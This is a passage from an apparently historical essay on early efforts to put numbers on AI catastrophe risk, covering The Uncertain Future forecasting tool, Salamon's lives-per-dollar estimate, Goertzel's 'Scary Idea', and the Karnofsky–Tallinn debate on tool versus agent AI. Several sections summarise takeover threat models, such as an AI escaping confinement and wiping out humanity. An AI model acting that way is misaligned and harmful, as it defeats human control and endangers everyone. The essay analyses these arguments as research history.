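e^(−0.025 × 60) ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

In the other 78% of cases, AI comes first four times out of five because its rate is four times as high. The chance is therefore 62% for AI and 16% for catastrophe. If brain boosting doubles the rate for AI after thirty years, the chance of AI rises to 73% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 14%. The yearly risk of catastrophe is unchanged, but AI more often arrives first and ends the run. So the tool's figure for catastrophe is the chance of one happening before AI, which is lower than the chance of one happening by 2070.

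### The simplifications

The model's largest simplification was to treat a user's uncertainty about each variable as independent of the others, which the developers admitted was false. In their example, if a rough copy of the brain is enough, programmers need less hardware and less knowledge of the brain than if they have to copy every neuron.

This can change the answer a good deal. Suppose there is an even chance that a rough copy is enough. If it is, the chance of sufficient hardware by 2050 is 95% and the chance of sufficient knowledge is 80%. If it isn't, the chances are 45% and 20%. On average they are 70% and 50%, as in the first example. A model that treats them as independent gives a 35% chance of having both. The correct answer is

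0.5 × (0.95 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.45 × 0.2) = 0.425, or about 43%.

The chance of having neither also rises, from 15% to about 23%. The developers expected the same effect if a user was too optimistic about technology in general, or if society progressed faster or slower than the user thought. In either case the model would give too little probability to very early AI and to long stagnation. This fault conflicted with the term "heavy-tailed" in the paper's subtitle, which meant that the model's distributions should leave plenty of room for extreme outcomes.

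In the model, better brains could also speed up AI research, but they could not raise the risk of disaster or speed up the work on still better brains. Rayhawk and colleagues called the work "an early trial project". They wanted to build a platform to which others could add variables and components fitted to historical data, but they warned that there was little professional experience with models of this kind.

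### Timelines, not AI risk

The Uncertain Future produced timeline estimates and could also show how likely a user thought it was that a war or another disaster would prevent AI. It did not estimate the chance that AI itself would cause a catastrophe, because each run ended when AI arrived. The FAQ warns that an intelligence explosion "could be catastrophic" if the AI's goals were not friendly to humans, but users had nowhere to enter how likely this was. To estimate the overall risk, a user had to supply her own probability that AI would cause a catastrophe if it arrived.

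### After the release

The Institute published the code in February 2011 under a licence that let anyone use and change it. The announcement, *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source (2011)*, called the tool the first web application for "making rigorous, scientific forecasts of transhumanist technologies". This was a much stronger claim than the conference paper had made. The tool could give users a consistent forecast, but one no more scientific than the guesses they had entered.

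The Institute also had a grant proposal for improving the tool, but it does not seem to have built the larger platform. After the Institute changed its name to MIRI, the tool's start page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, still had the same four questions and required Java 6. Browsers no longer run Java applets, so visitors could not fill in the questionnaire even if the site were intact.

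In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues revived the idea of tracing a disagreement to its parts. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three forecasters with very good records, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. Like The Uncertain Future, they used simplified Bayesian networks, but they applied them to whether AI will cause human extinction, a question The Uncertain Future had left out.

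### Eight lives for a dollar

The Institute held its Singularity Summit conference in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. The programme in *Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) includes a talk by Yudkowsky on cognitive biases and giant risks, and one by Salamon called "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation". Salamon gave the conference's first and last talks.

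Salamon's first talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, gave no dates or odds. She told the audience that nobody knew when AI would arrive, and she set aside Moore's law. She argued that almost any powerful intelligence, whatever its goals, could probably find a better use for the atoms in people's bodies, so practically any AI not carefully designed to spare humans was likely to destroy them. Her closing talk used numbers. A sceptical blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine about technology and society, reported two of them, a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected.

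The blogger guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending. If so, it is much lower than the opening talk might suggest, but the two are compatible. In the talk, the speaker described what an uncontrolled AI would do, while the 7% also has to allow for the chance that nobody builds one or that its builders control it. The report gives no date for the 7%, so it is hard to compare with the Oxford survey's 5% by 2100.

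These two inputs give the expected number of deaths:

0.07 × 7 billion = 490 million.

Salamon estimated that every $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, or about eight per dollar, and that every half day of work would also save about 800. A commenter quoted her exact words in August 2011, under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), and added that the figure was also on her slide.

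To get from 490 million to eight, she also needed to know how much of the risk a dollar removes. If she counted only deaths avoided among people then alive, the inputs and the result imply that each dollar removes one part in

490 million ÷ 8 ≈ 61 million

of the risk. At that rate $61 million would remove all of it. Presumably she did not believe this, since the first dollars given to a small field should do more good than later ones. But it shows how much depends on this input, for which nobody had any data. Here is the result for other values, keeping the 7% and the 7 billion and assuming that every dollar does equal good:

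| Cost of removing the whole risk | Lives saved per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| $61 million | 8 | 12.5 cents |
| $1 billion | 0.49 | $2 |
| $100 billion | 0.0049 | $200 |
| $1 trillion | 0.00049 | $2,000 |

For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell thought in 2009 that a health charity called VillageReach would save lives for under $1,000 each. AI research saves lives for less than that in the first three rows of the table, but for more in the last. So a donor who completely accepted Salamon's 7% risk estimate could still reasonably have given the money to VillageReach. An error in that estimate matters less than the differences between the rows, unless the error is enormous. If the true risk was 3.5%, saving a life would cost 25 cents instead of 12.5. The table leaves out the possibility that the money does harm, for example by hastening AI.

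Salamon sensibly told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it relied on many simplifications and estimates, and to recalculate more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said that the bargain seemed "robust" after she had discussed it with many people, and that a slow takeoff might reduce the result by a factor of ten. That is a small allowance for error, since one of the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

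### What supporters and critics did with the figure

In a comment on the 2011 appeal, Peter Wildeford wrote that eight lives for a dollar was "an awful, awful lot" and that he would give to the Institute if the claim was true. Another commenter thought that a back-of-the-envelope calculation that gave such a result was probably wrong. The size of the result was a fair reason for suspicion, but it didn't refute the calculation, because with 7 billion lives at stake even a very small effect on the risk gives a large number of lives per dollar. The commenter needed to say which input was too high.

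In a more careful reply under the same Singularity Institute appeal, a commenter converted the figure into probabilities. Saving eight lives out of 7 billion per dollar is equivalent to about a one-in-a-billion chance per dollar of preventing human extinction. Doubling the Institute's budget for a year, which the commenter's arithmetic implies was roughly half a million dollars, would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing it. He did not find this "obviously crazy", though he would not have believed it of an organisation just because it claimed to be reducing the risk. Someone else agreed with the figure and doubted that any credible method could give one ten times lower.

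Converting the startling number this way lets people discuss whether another half a million dollars would give this group one chance in 2,000 of saving the world. With Salamon's figure of 7% for the total risk, the group would have to remove about 0.7% of that risk in a year. That sounds ambitious for a handful of researchers, but the claim is no longer obviously absurd or obviously a bargain.

People repeated the figure more often than its caveats. In 2013 the critic Alexander Kruel listed it on his website as eight lives saved per dollar donated to MIRI. Salamon's defenders objected that she had been talking about reducing the risk, not about gifts to one organisation, and that Kruel had left out her warnings. Critics replied that she had put the figure on a slide. Both complaints seem justified. According to The New Atlantis, she ended the talk by asking people to fund AI research and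 the Institute, so listeners could hardly avoid connecting the figure with a donation. Salamon later said that the matter seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009. Her estimate of what a donation achieved was lower, though still high, and she would not call any particular calculation robust.

### Where the numbers came from

The FAQ for The Uncertain Future answered the objection to invented probabilities. It argued that people can refuse to *state* probabilities, but that it is much harder to refuse to *have* them. A pedestrian looks left and right for cars but not up for falling anvils, so she must think cars more probable, although she has no statistics on anvils. Similarly, a colony on Mars is more likely than one on Neptune, and a colony of humans on Neptune is more likely than one of badgers.

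This only partly answers Yudkowsky, who had already agreed that the laws of probability apply to people who never calculate anything. The pedestrian needs to know only which danger is greater, not whether the chance of an anvil is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Salamon's calculation needed actual quantities because it multiplied its inputs, so the result changed in proportion to each of them.

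Another answer in the FAQ has the same weakness. If a user enters 5% and the real figure is one in a million, the developers wrote, "You'll probably be OK." A person who gives something a 5% chance expects it to turn out false about 19 times in 20, and someone who says one in a million and later has to raise it to 5% has made a much worse mistake. This is correct as advice on calibration, but a donor who relies on the 5% estimate may still waste money. If the real figure for Salamon's 7% had been one in a million, saving a life would have cost about $8,750 on her other assumptions.

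Some of the tool's inputs drew on decades of measurements of computing power and on neuroscientists' counts of neurons and synapses, but nobody had measured the chance that AI is possible in principle, or the time needed to discover the right software. As in Bostrom's calculation of 1998, the result was no more reliable than the guess about software. Salamon later wrote with Muehlhauser that a gut feeling about when AI will be created "is probably wrong", a sentence that MIRI quoted in a post on AI forecasts. Splitting one gut feeling into several still leaves the user with guesses, and it can introduce a bias, because every further condition lowers the product. If the user in the first example also decided that AI needs adequate funding and a tolerant government, at 0.8 each, her estimate would fall from 28% to 18% without any new evidence.

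The tool is easier to defend as a check on one's own beliefs. A user who feels 80% sure of AI by 2050, but finds that her separate answers imply 28%, learns that at least one of these figures is wrong. Either she combined the parts badly in her head, or her overall impression used information that the separate questions missed. Yudkowsky had allowed that stating numbers could expose such contradictions. The FAQ also advised people to widen their curves, because most are overconfident, and to repeat the questionnaire later and average the results. It advised against starting from the default curves, because people who do so usually adjust too little. But Bishop had planned to show a default curve that users could simply accept, which must have made this advice hard to follow.

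The developers told users to enter their best estimates rather than cautious ones, because caution belongs in decisions, not beliefs. Someone who feared that others would exaggerate her figure could still enter it honestly and look at the result in private. Rayhawk and colleagues seem to have kept their own results private too. Their paper explains in detail how to build a forecast but gives no date for AI and no probability from any of the five.

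## 2010 to 2012: the demand that the Singularity Institute publish its numbers

The Uncertain Future asked visitors for their probabilities, but its developers published none of their own. Between 2010 and 2012, critics, sympathisers and possible donors asked the Singularity Institute more directly how likely an AI catastrophe was, and how anyone there had worked it out. They got a handful of figures, mostly in blog comments.

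### "Futurists, stick your neck out!"

In July 2010, two transhumanists on an existential risk mailing list disagreed about giving probability estimates. The list belonged to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank run by James Hughes, the sociologist who had spoken about prophecy at the 2008 Oxford conference. On 11 July, Hughes told Anissimov that he had "no problem with probability estimates" but was less and less willing to offer any himself. He said the collapse of the Soviet Union had shown him how unpredictable history is, whatever Kurzweil's charts might suggest.

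Anissimov had evidently given a number, and he stood by it. In a message that day he urged people to stop taking the numbers "so damn seriously" and to treat them as subjective probabilities. He argued that anyone who wants to revise an expert's "pretty likely" in light of new evidence has to convert it into a probability anyway, so the expert might as well do it. "Futurists, stick your neck out!" he wrote, adding that his work on The Uncertain Future had taught him to value experts who gave figures that others could record and check.

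I think the Soviet example supports giving wide ranges more than it supports silence. Someone who in 1985 gave the Soviet Union a 5% chance of collapsing within ten years would have done better than someone who thought it impossible, and readers could have used a list of such forecasts to judge whom to trust next time. But Anissimov's point about checking does not apply to human extinction.

Hughes also wondered why people with high estimates of the risk were not waging a desperate political and military struggle to stop AI research. In his description, half of the subculture expected AI to solve all of humanity's problems, and the other half, which included the Singularity Institute, was about 75% certain that AI would kill everyone. Yet the second group invited the first to its conferences and gave them standing ovations.

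When someone repeated Hughes's remarks on LessWrong, a commenter whose own guess was 75% or more replied that such a struggle would delay AI by a few years at most, so work on Friendly AI was the better bet. Another commenter thought a ban might delay it by ten years. The 75% estimate made Hughes's question much stronger, but it could not settle which approach was better, because that also depends on how well a ban would work and what people would do with the extra time.

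### Goertzel and the Scary Idea

The Institute had helped to pay for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AI project, in 2008. He had also been the Institute's director of research for a while, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. In 2010, when he was still one of its advisers, he wrote a blog post about his current AI work. A number of readers influenced by the Institute told him that building an AI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and one compared it to committing the Holocaust.

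He answered in October 2010 with an essay, which the IEET also published, against what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had found no clear argument for it anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, so he put one together himself:

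- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with a rough copy of them would soon drift away from them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

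Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust, since they had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected AI to reach that level gradually. He had no strong sense of how likely the different outcomes of a takeoff were if the AI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was.

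He also doubted, as he had in his 2004 argument with Yudkowsky, that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, and physicists sometimes revise those. It also needs a mathematically precise definition of safety, which nobody had.

Goertzel agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, but he complained that people had shown this to be possible and then spoken as if they had shown it to be likely. He added that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil all knew the Institute's case and did not accept the Scary Idea either.

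A person can reject "highly likely" and still be very worried. One LessWrong commenter recalled that Bostrom put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 20% if somebody developed AI by 2100, and the chance of AI by then at nearly 50%. If the commenter remembered correctly, Bostrom's overall estimate of the risk from AI was about 10%, and AI was the most likely existential risk that anyone had identified. Goertzel could therefore count him as an opponent of the Scary Idea even though the Institute could count him as an ally.

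The Scary Idea implied that people should neither build advanced AI nor publish theories about how to build it. Goertzel instead wanted to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behaved, and then decide whether to go on. He also thought delay would cause deaths, because advanced AI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. The argument continued in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which begins with a list of points on which the two agreed, including that humans are "on a risky course in general".

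### What Kruel asked for

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, read Goertzel's essay and in November 2010 published a formal request for the Institute, or anyone else who believed the Scary Idea, to set out "concisely and mathematically" how they had decided that Friendly AI should be their top priority. He asked them to state their probability distributions and show how they had arrived at those numbers and not others. He also asked what the Institute expected AI researchers to do, and why.

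He gave two models for such a paper. In one, Hanson works through his own estimate for the simulation argument. In the other, the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok explain how much they think it matters to deflect asteroids. In both cases a reader who disagrees can change an input and see how the answer changes.

Kruel accepted guesses, but he objected that the Institute implied a high probability of disaster without giving anyone the means to recalculate it. The Uncertain Future had let users do this only for the date of AI. Someone in the thread, almost certainly Kruel, explained that he wanted a formula with variables, so that people could put in their own values and compare AI with global warming or grey goo. He was not asking for probabilities that would survive academic peer review.

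Kruel also wanted the paper to consider that caution could itself be dangerous, because a civilisation that refuses every technology it cannot prove safe might lack the means to stop an asteroid. He wanted it to address the Fermi paradox too, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. An AI that had killed its makers and converted everything within reach into paperclips ought to be visible from a great distance. Since nobody has seen one, he thought unfriendly AI might not be the most dangerous existential risk.

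The argument is clever, and Kruel was right that it uses real observations, which are rare in this subject. But it shows at most that few civilisations near enough for us to see have built such an AI. If intelligent life is extremely rare, there may be nobody else to make that mistake, and we can learn very little from the empty sky about what would happen if humans made it.

### The replies

The commenters gave several reasons why the Institute had published no such paper, and the reasons were not very consistent. One wrote that the subject was "really complex" and that nobody who understood it had found time to spell it out. Another gave a "professional opinion" that the paper would not be useful and invited Kruel to write it himself. This commenter's phrase "your and our purposes" suggests a connection with the Institute. A third was busy but hoped to write up some rough calculations soon.

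Someone else answered that the argument could be stated very briefly, but that most people would reject one of its premises because of their biases. The commenter repeated the usual case for a hard takeoff, and compared the chance that one would go well by luck to the chance of getting a hole in one by hitting a golf ball in a random direction from a random spot on Earth. But this explains only why an AI with randomly chosen goals would be dangerous. AI developers do not choose goals at random, and it is hard to say how much better than random their choices would be.

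The most careful reply came from a commenter who argued that there were no data, so even if one divided the question into parts, the estimate for each part would be an intuition, accurate at best to within a factor of ten. The commenter suspected that the Institute gave no numbers for this reason, and that publishing them would only give people who had already made up their minds "something to attack".

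Critics also attacked the lack of numbers. Someone, probably Kruel, replied that there were no statistics for many other dangers either, and asked whether people should worry equally about occultists summoning supernatural powers. An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten can still distinguish a 10% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Another commenter said he had too often seen a futurist claim to have a Bayesian calculation, then fall silent when somebody asked to see it. He warned that a number pulled out of thin air and run through a formula is "still a number pulled out of thin air".

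Goertzel agreed that a formal argument would be interesting, and predicted that uncertainty in its premises would give the conclusion a very broad range of probabilities. He expected that people could not then say with confidence that advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would almost certainly end badly, or that it almost certainly would not.

Goertzel was probably right about the range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reasonable person could put the chance of a hard takeoff anywhere from 5% to 80%, and the chance that it would end badly anywhere from 5% to 90%. The product could then be anything from 0.25% to 72%. A range that wide counts against the Scary Idea as he had worded it, but he admitted that it counts just as much against ignoring the problem.

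A group from LessWrong meetups in southern California offered to try. They had started on a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. In this one, the accident was unfriendly AI, and readers could enter their own probabilities.

### The figures that did appear

People mentioned most of the numbers from these years in passing, and those who repeat them usually leave out the conditions. The figures attributed to Hanson and Bostrom are also second-hand.

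| Who | Figure | Event | Condition or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | "easily larger than 10%" | badly made AI wipes out humanity | none stated |
| Yudkowsky | "not under 5%" | existential risk from AI | none stated |
| Hanson | 1% to 50% | existential risk from AI of any kind | none stated |
| Hanson | about 1% | an AI built by a very small group takes over the world | none stated |
| Bostrom | about 20% | existential risk from AI | if AI is developed by 2100 |
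| Nilsson | 0.01% | AI causes human extinction | within this century |

Hanson's two figures differ because one covers more risks than the other. His 1% was for the sudden takeover that he and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008. The wider figure also included AI from large companies and governments, wars over AI, and competition among AIs that gradually destroys everything people value. About four-fifths of it came from brain emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers.

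The commenter who reported the range of 1% to 50% explained that Hanson was confident he would end up somewhere inside it once he had thought longer. That already commits him to something. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, since otherwise they should change their mind now. If he thought every value from 1% to 50% equally likely, the average is about 25%. If he thought he was as likely to land between 1% and 2% as between 25% and 50%, it is

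(0.50 − 0.01) ÷ ln(0.50 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.125, or 12.5%.

Both answers are above Yudkowsky's minimum, although Hanson was considered the sceptic. Someone who heard only the 1% figure would have got the wrong impression of him.

The lowest figure came from Nils Nilsson, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford. Kruel had begun to write to experts with a set of questions about AI risk. The first he approached, Marvin Minsky, never replied, but Nilsson did. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and a 90% chance that within five years such an AI would modify itself into a superintelligence. Multiplying these gives a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2055. Yet he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01%. So even if all of that risk came from those superintelligences, the chance that one of them kills everyone could be no more than

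0.0001 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.00022, or about 1 in 4,500.

A LessWrong commenter found this combination odd and wondered whether Nilsson thought that superintelligence alone would not help an AI very much, which would make his answers consistent. They are also more informative than a general statement of scepticism, because they show that he did not dispute the Institute's dates or even a fast takeoff, but disagreed about what would happen next. Another commenter took his answers as a fairly warm endorsement of the Institute's project, although Nilsson ranked it below global warming.

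### Why Yudkowsky gave only a minimum

Yudkowsky gave his minimum of 10% in an online argument with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. He wrote that if somebody could show by a qualitative argument that the risk was under about 1%, the Institute would drop AI until it had dealt with "everything more realistic". He was comparing AI with other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology, which would then deserve the money more. For this decision he only needed to know whether the risk was above or below 1%, so a minimum of 10% was enough, whether the true figure was 11% or 95%.

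He was reluctant to be more precise, and called it a sin to assign exact probabilities to such topics, like giving five significant digits for a quantity that nobody can calculate so precisely. His 2008 essay had recommended words over invented numbers, so "easily larger than 10%" was a small retreat. He still refused to give a date. He told an interviewer who asked about timescales that he had no logical way of knowing, and he thought it much harder to guess when an intelligence explosion would happen than whether it would. But he did seem to have some distribution over dates in mind, since a commenter remembered him saying that about half of his planning was for a Singularity before roughly 2040.

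One reader was delighted to get a figure ("Finally, some quantification!") and then pointed out that the sentence could be read in several ways. The strongest reading was that the odds of AI wiping out humanity are easily above 10%, and the weakest was that there is a compelling argument for odds of at least 1%. The reader asked for a calculation that would support even the weakest claim, and wished that Yudkowsky had given a date. Another reader jokingly offered to bet against Yudkowsky at 1000:1.

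A third commenter supplied a calculation of sorts. People will eventually write a program that can modify itself and reach human-level intelligence. It will improve until nobody can predict it, it will be able to escape from any confinement, and it will then be able to wipe out humanity if its goals lead that way. The commenter gave all of these steps high probabilities and could not imagine a rational total below 12%, provided that civilisation lasted long enough. The chance that people would destroy themselves before then felt like less than eleven in twelve, which leaves at least one in twelve for getting as far as AI. This gives

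0.12 × 1/12 = 0.01, or 1%,

which is exactly the line Yudkowsky had drawn. I suspect that the commenter worked backwards from it. The result is presentable, but a calculation whose inputs somebody has chosen to reach a target adds nothing to the opinion they started with.

### Public relations

Yudkowsky gave his other figure while advising people at the Institute on how to argue. He repeatedly told them never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing", because this sounds like an attempt to shut down debate about the probability. It is also the kind of thing people say when they have a weak case, and listeners may recognise this instinctively. He insisted that the risk was not under 5% and said supporters should directly dispute any claim that it was, since a low number immediately wins the argument emotionally.

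This was partly a matter of persuasion, but there is a better reason to avoid appealing to small probabilities. If enormous stakes make any chance of a disaster worth addressing, the same is true of every such disaster somebody can describe, including the one involving Kruel's occultists. A donor choosing among them still has to ask which is more probable, though the appeal was supposed to make that unnecessary.

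One reader who rarely disagreed with Yudkowsky did so on this point. Their estimate was also not under 5%, but they would avoid debating it with newcomers. They preferred to interest people in existential risks generally, then point out that AI was the least studied of these and the hardest to understand. They thought a danger so poorly understood was alarming for that reason alone. This is a sensible argument for funding more research, but a weaker one for a particular project, since a poorly understood risk may also turn out to be tiny.

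Others thought the discussion was hopeless. One commenter gave the familiar reasons why nobody can test an estimate of the probability of extinction, and called any human estimate "practically worthless". Somebody replied that having little confidence in an estimate means one's opinion is spread over a wide range, but doesn't change its average. The first commenter accepted that people need the probability to guide their actions, but doubted that any two of them would agree on it.

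When Hughes asked why the Institute's supporters seemed so calm about the end of the world, another subscriber to his list guessed that they were keeping a low profile until they had more power. I know of no evidence for this. But an organisation that asks for money to prevent a catastrophe and declines to estimate how likely it is should expect people to speculate about its motives.

### One chance in a billion

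The most extreme estimate of the period came from a critic on LessWrong, who told Yudkowsky that he had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of playing a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project.

Another commenter took the figure apart. It has two factors, the chance that anyone creates human-level AI in the not-too-distant future, and the chance that Yudkowsky plays a critical part if they do. The commenter's own estimate for the first was 0.8, but to be generous he let the critic have 0.01. The second factor must then be below 10⁻⁷. If there are ten critical roles and they go to qualified people at random, there would have to be 100 million candidates about as well qualified as Yudkowsky. Only 3.3 million people worked in all computing and mathematical occupations together, and perhaps one in a hundred of them had heard of Friendly AI. With those 33,000 people as the candidates,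 the probability is

0.01 × 10 ÷ 33,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶,

about three thousand times the critic's figure.

The critic had some good answers. He argued that the best researchers in pure mathematics are many orders of magnitude more productive than ordinary ones, and that the same may be true of Friendly AI, so the roles would not go to people at random. He doubted that the Institute's staff were near the top. The calculation also assumed that somebody builds a Friendly AI before an unfriendly one, and "not-too-distant" was vague. These points could reduce the estimate substantially, but they would have to reduce it by a factor of three thousand to bring it down to his number.

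This seems to me the best example from these years of how stating a number can be useful. The figure of one in a billion led to a discussion of how many people could do the work and how much they differ, whereas "You will probably fail" would have led to a quarrel about Yudkowsky's talent. The critic even accepted his opponent's principle that people should not disagree by more than a couple of orders of magnitude unless somebody lacks information or has made a mistake.

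The exchange also shows why people prefer to keep their numbers to themselves. The commenter who did the arithmetic then told the critic that Yudkowsky would rightly refuse to engage with him until he improved his rationality skills. The critic was troubled that someone could dismiss him so readily over one estimate.

### Karnofsky and Tallinn

Donors had a more practical reason to ask for numbers. In a June 2010 post, GiveWell (2010) acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" from AI and called it a shame that many people laughed at the subject, but did not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute. As with Salamon's calculation, the harder question for a donor was how much of the risk the money could remove.

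Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell with a colleague, discussed this by phone in May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Institute who had helped create Skype. They continued by email until 24 June. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited account of the call, together with the emails.

Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was by then the usual name for human-level AI and beyond. He compared himself to a man with a terminal disease who looks for a cure without asking whether the research has commercial uses. He thought he and Karnofsky should spend a day going through the evidence to see whether their estimates moved closer.

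Karnofsky had described AGI as very far in the future, and Tallinn asked him to put a number on that. Tallinn's own estimate was at least a 10% chance of AGI within twenty years, which Karnofsky found reasonable. Karnofsky explained that by "far" he meant that much other technology would come first. He expected a series of powerful specialised AIs before AGI, and thought they would make the Institute's current work obsolete. For example, he thought an AI that was superhuman only at philosophy could quickly redo everything the Institute had done.

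They disagreed more about what AGI would be like. Karnofsky expected something like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. A much more powerful program of this kind would predict the results of many possible actions, score them, and show the best to its user. He thought such a program would be safe if its user had good intentions. A greedy user might take over the world with it, but would ignore research on Friendliness anyway.

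Tallinn thought the danger lay in the part of the program that makes predictions, because a system intelligent enough to predict the world might use dangerous means to work out an answer. He added that someone could easily attach a simple second program that carried out whatever the first one suggested, and that the developers, who are always short of good programmers, would be tempted to let it improve itself. Karnofsky replied that a program can calculate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do when they think ahead. He also saw no reason for its owners to risk letting it loose when it could already design new medicines or weapons for them.

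Karnofsky generally avoided numbers. When he wrote that the Institute was "almost guaranteeing" that its work would be useless, Tallinn asked him to talk about probabilities instead of guarantees. Karnofsky answered that putting a number on something he had very little sense of sometimes "damages rather than helps the clarity of the message". By "almost guaranteeing" he meant a probability about as high as he would give on any question of this kind, and he was not sure what that number was.

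Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a belief, held with at least 99% confidence, that the first AGI will be like Google Maps, that it will have no harmful side effects, and that nobody will use it to build a more dangerous kind of AGI. He gave this combination a probability of less than 10% just because it contained too many "ands", and probably less than 1% after he considered the other evidence.

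Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view. He thought it most likely that specialised AI would overtake the Institute's work, and quite possible that the whole way of thinking was wrong and these conversations would look silly in fifty years. He gave most of the remaining probability to the Google Maps scenario. To illustrate with invented numbers, he might give 60% to specialised AI, 30% to the wrong framework, and 10% to an AGI that arrives more or less as the Institute imagined, with a 90% chance that such an AGI is like Google Maps. The Google Maps scenario would then have a probability of only 9%, yet the Institute's work would matter in only 1% of cases. Tallinn's objection about "ands" does not apply to this position, because it gives three separate ways for the work to be useless.

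Karnofsky added that any prediction can be reworded as a long chain of conditions. The Institute's usefulness seemed to him to depend on such a chain, while Tallinn thought the same of the safe AGI. This is the difficulty with Yudkowsky's warnings about detailed stories, and the two men could not resolve it by counting steps. Tallinn spent several weeks attacking a scenario that Karnofsky considered fairly improbable, so they might have got further if Karnofsky had written down three or four rough percentages in May.

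Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei worried that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they expected, so that their attempts to defuse it could set it off. He thought the division of AI into friendly and unfriendly was so vague that it would probably not apply to what actually happened. Someone with this worry can hardly estimate the probability of unfriendly AI, because he doubts that the term will describe anything.

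### Karnofsky's two figures of 90%

A year later Karnofsky overcame his reluctance. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, he explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Institute and stated two probabilities, both above 90%.

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had designed an AI with what it believed to be Friendly goals, that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety and found no fault, and that the Institute then switched it on. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome at over 90%. He argued that the definition of safety or the AI's model of the world might be wrong, and that by the Institute's own reasoning a small error would be enough to cause disaster. He also argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

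His other figure was for the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant". For this he relied on the arguments he had used with Tallinn. He now called the Google Maps type a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent", which carries out the best action without asking. The Institute seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent. He thought tools were much safer, and feared that the Institute was making a disaster more likely by encouraging people to build agents.

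The first figure applies only if somebody builds and starts a particular kind of machine, and the second is about whether a concept will be useful, so neither is an estimate of the risk from AI. A reader who remembers only that Karnofsky gave a 90% chance of disaster will mistakenly think he was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Both figures are minimums, like Yudkowsky's, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no "tight argument" for the first. He was asking the Institute for better arguments than he could offer himself, but that was fair, since the Institute was asking for money.

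One can combine the two figures, although he did not. If there is less than a 10% chance that Friendliness matters, and less than a 10% chance that such an AI turns out well if it does, the chance of both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or under 1%,

before allowing for the likelihood that the Institute never builds anything. With billions of lives at stake, a supporter could accept both of Karnofsky's numbers and still think the small remaining chance worth paying for.

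Karnofsky had heard this argument many times, and the essay has a section on it called "But if there's even a chance …". He considered it a form of Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If you give the promise any probability above zero, the stranger can name a reward so large that, by expected value, you ought to pay. Karnofsky concluded that nobody should act on an expected value calculated from a guessed probability in this way. He could also question whether the expected value was positive, because if the Institute's work made a catastrophe slightly more likely, larger stakes would strengthen the case against funding it.

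Karnofsky noted in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, who had led the Institute until recently, also rejected the appeal to small chances. But Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the Institute's supporters he met agreed with much of his criticism and still defended their donations on the grounds that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would make it the best charity.

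Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, had read a draft of the critique. He thought some of the objections were correct, especially those about past mismanagement, and that the others were wrong but nobody had yet answered them clearly in writing. He put the argument about tool AI in the second group, and he listed the improvements he and others had made since 2009. Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply about tool AI alone. The Institute maintained that tool AI has dangers of its own and that working out which designs are safe is part of a Friendly AI researcher's job. In its view, Karnofsky had therefore presented part of its work as an alternative to it.

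The two sides agreed that they disagreed partly because of deep differences over Pascal's Mugging. A published risk estimate would not have resolved those differences. GiveWell had accepted in 2010 that the risks were enormous, and Karnofsky doubted whether the Singularity Institute could do anything to reduce them.

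## 2012 to 2019: expert surveys, studies of failed predictions and withheld forecasts

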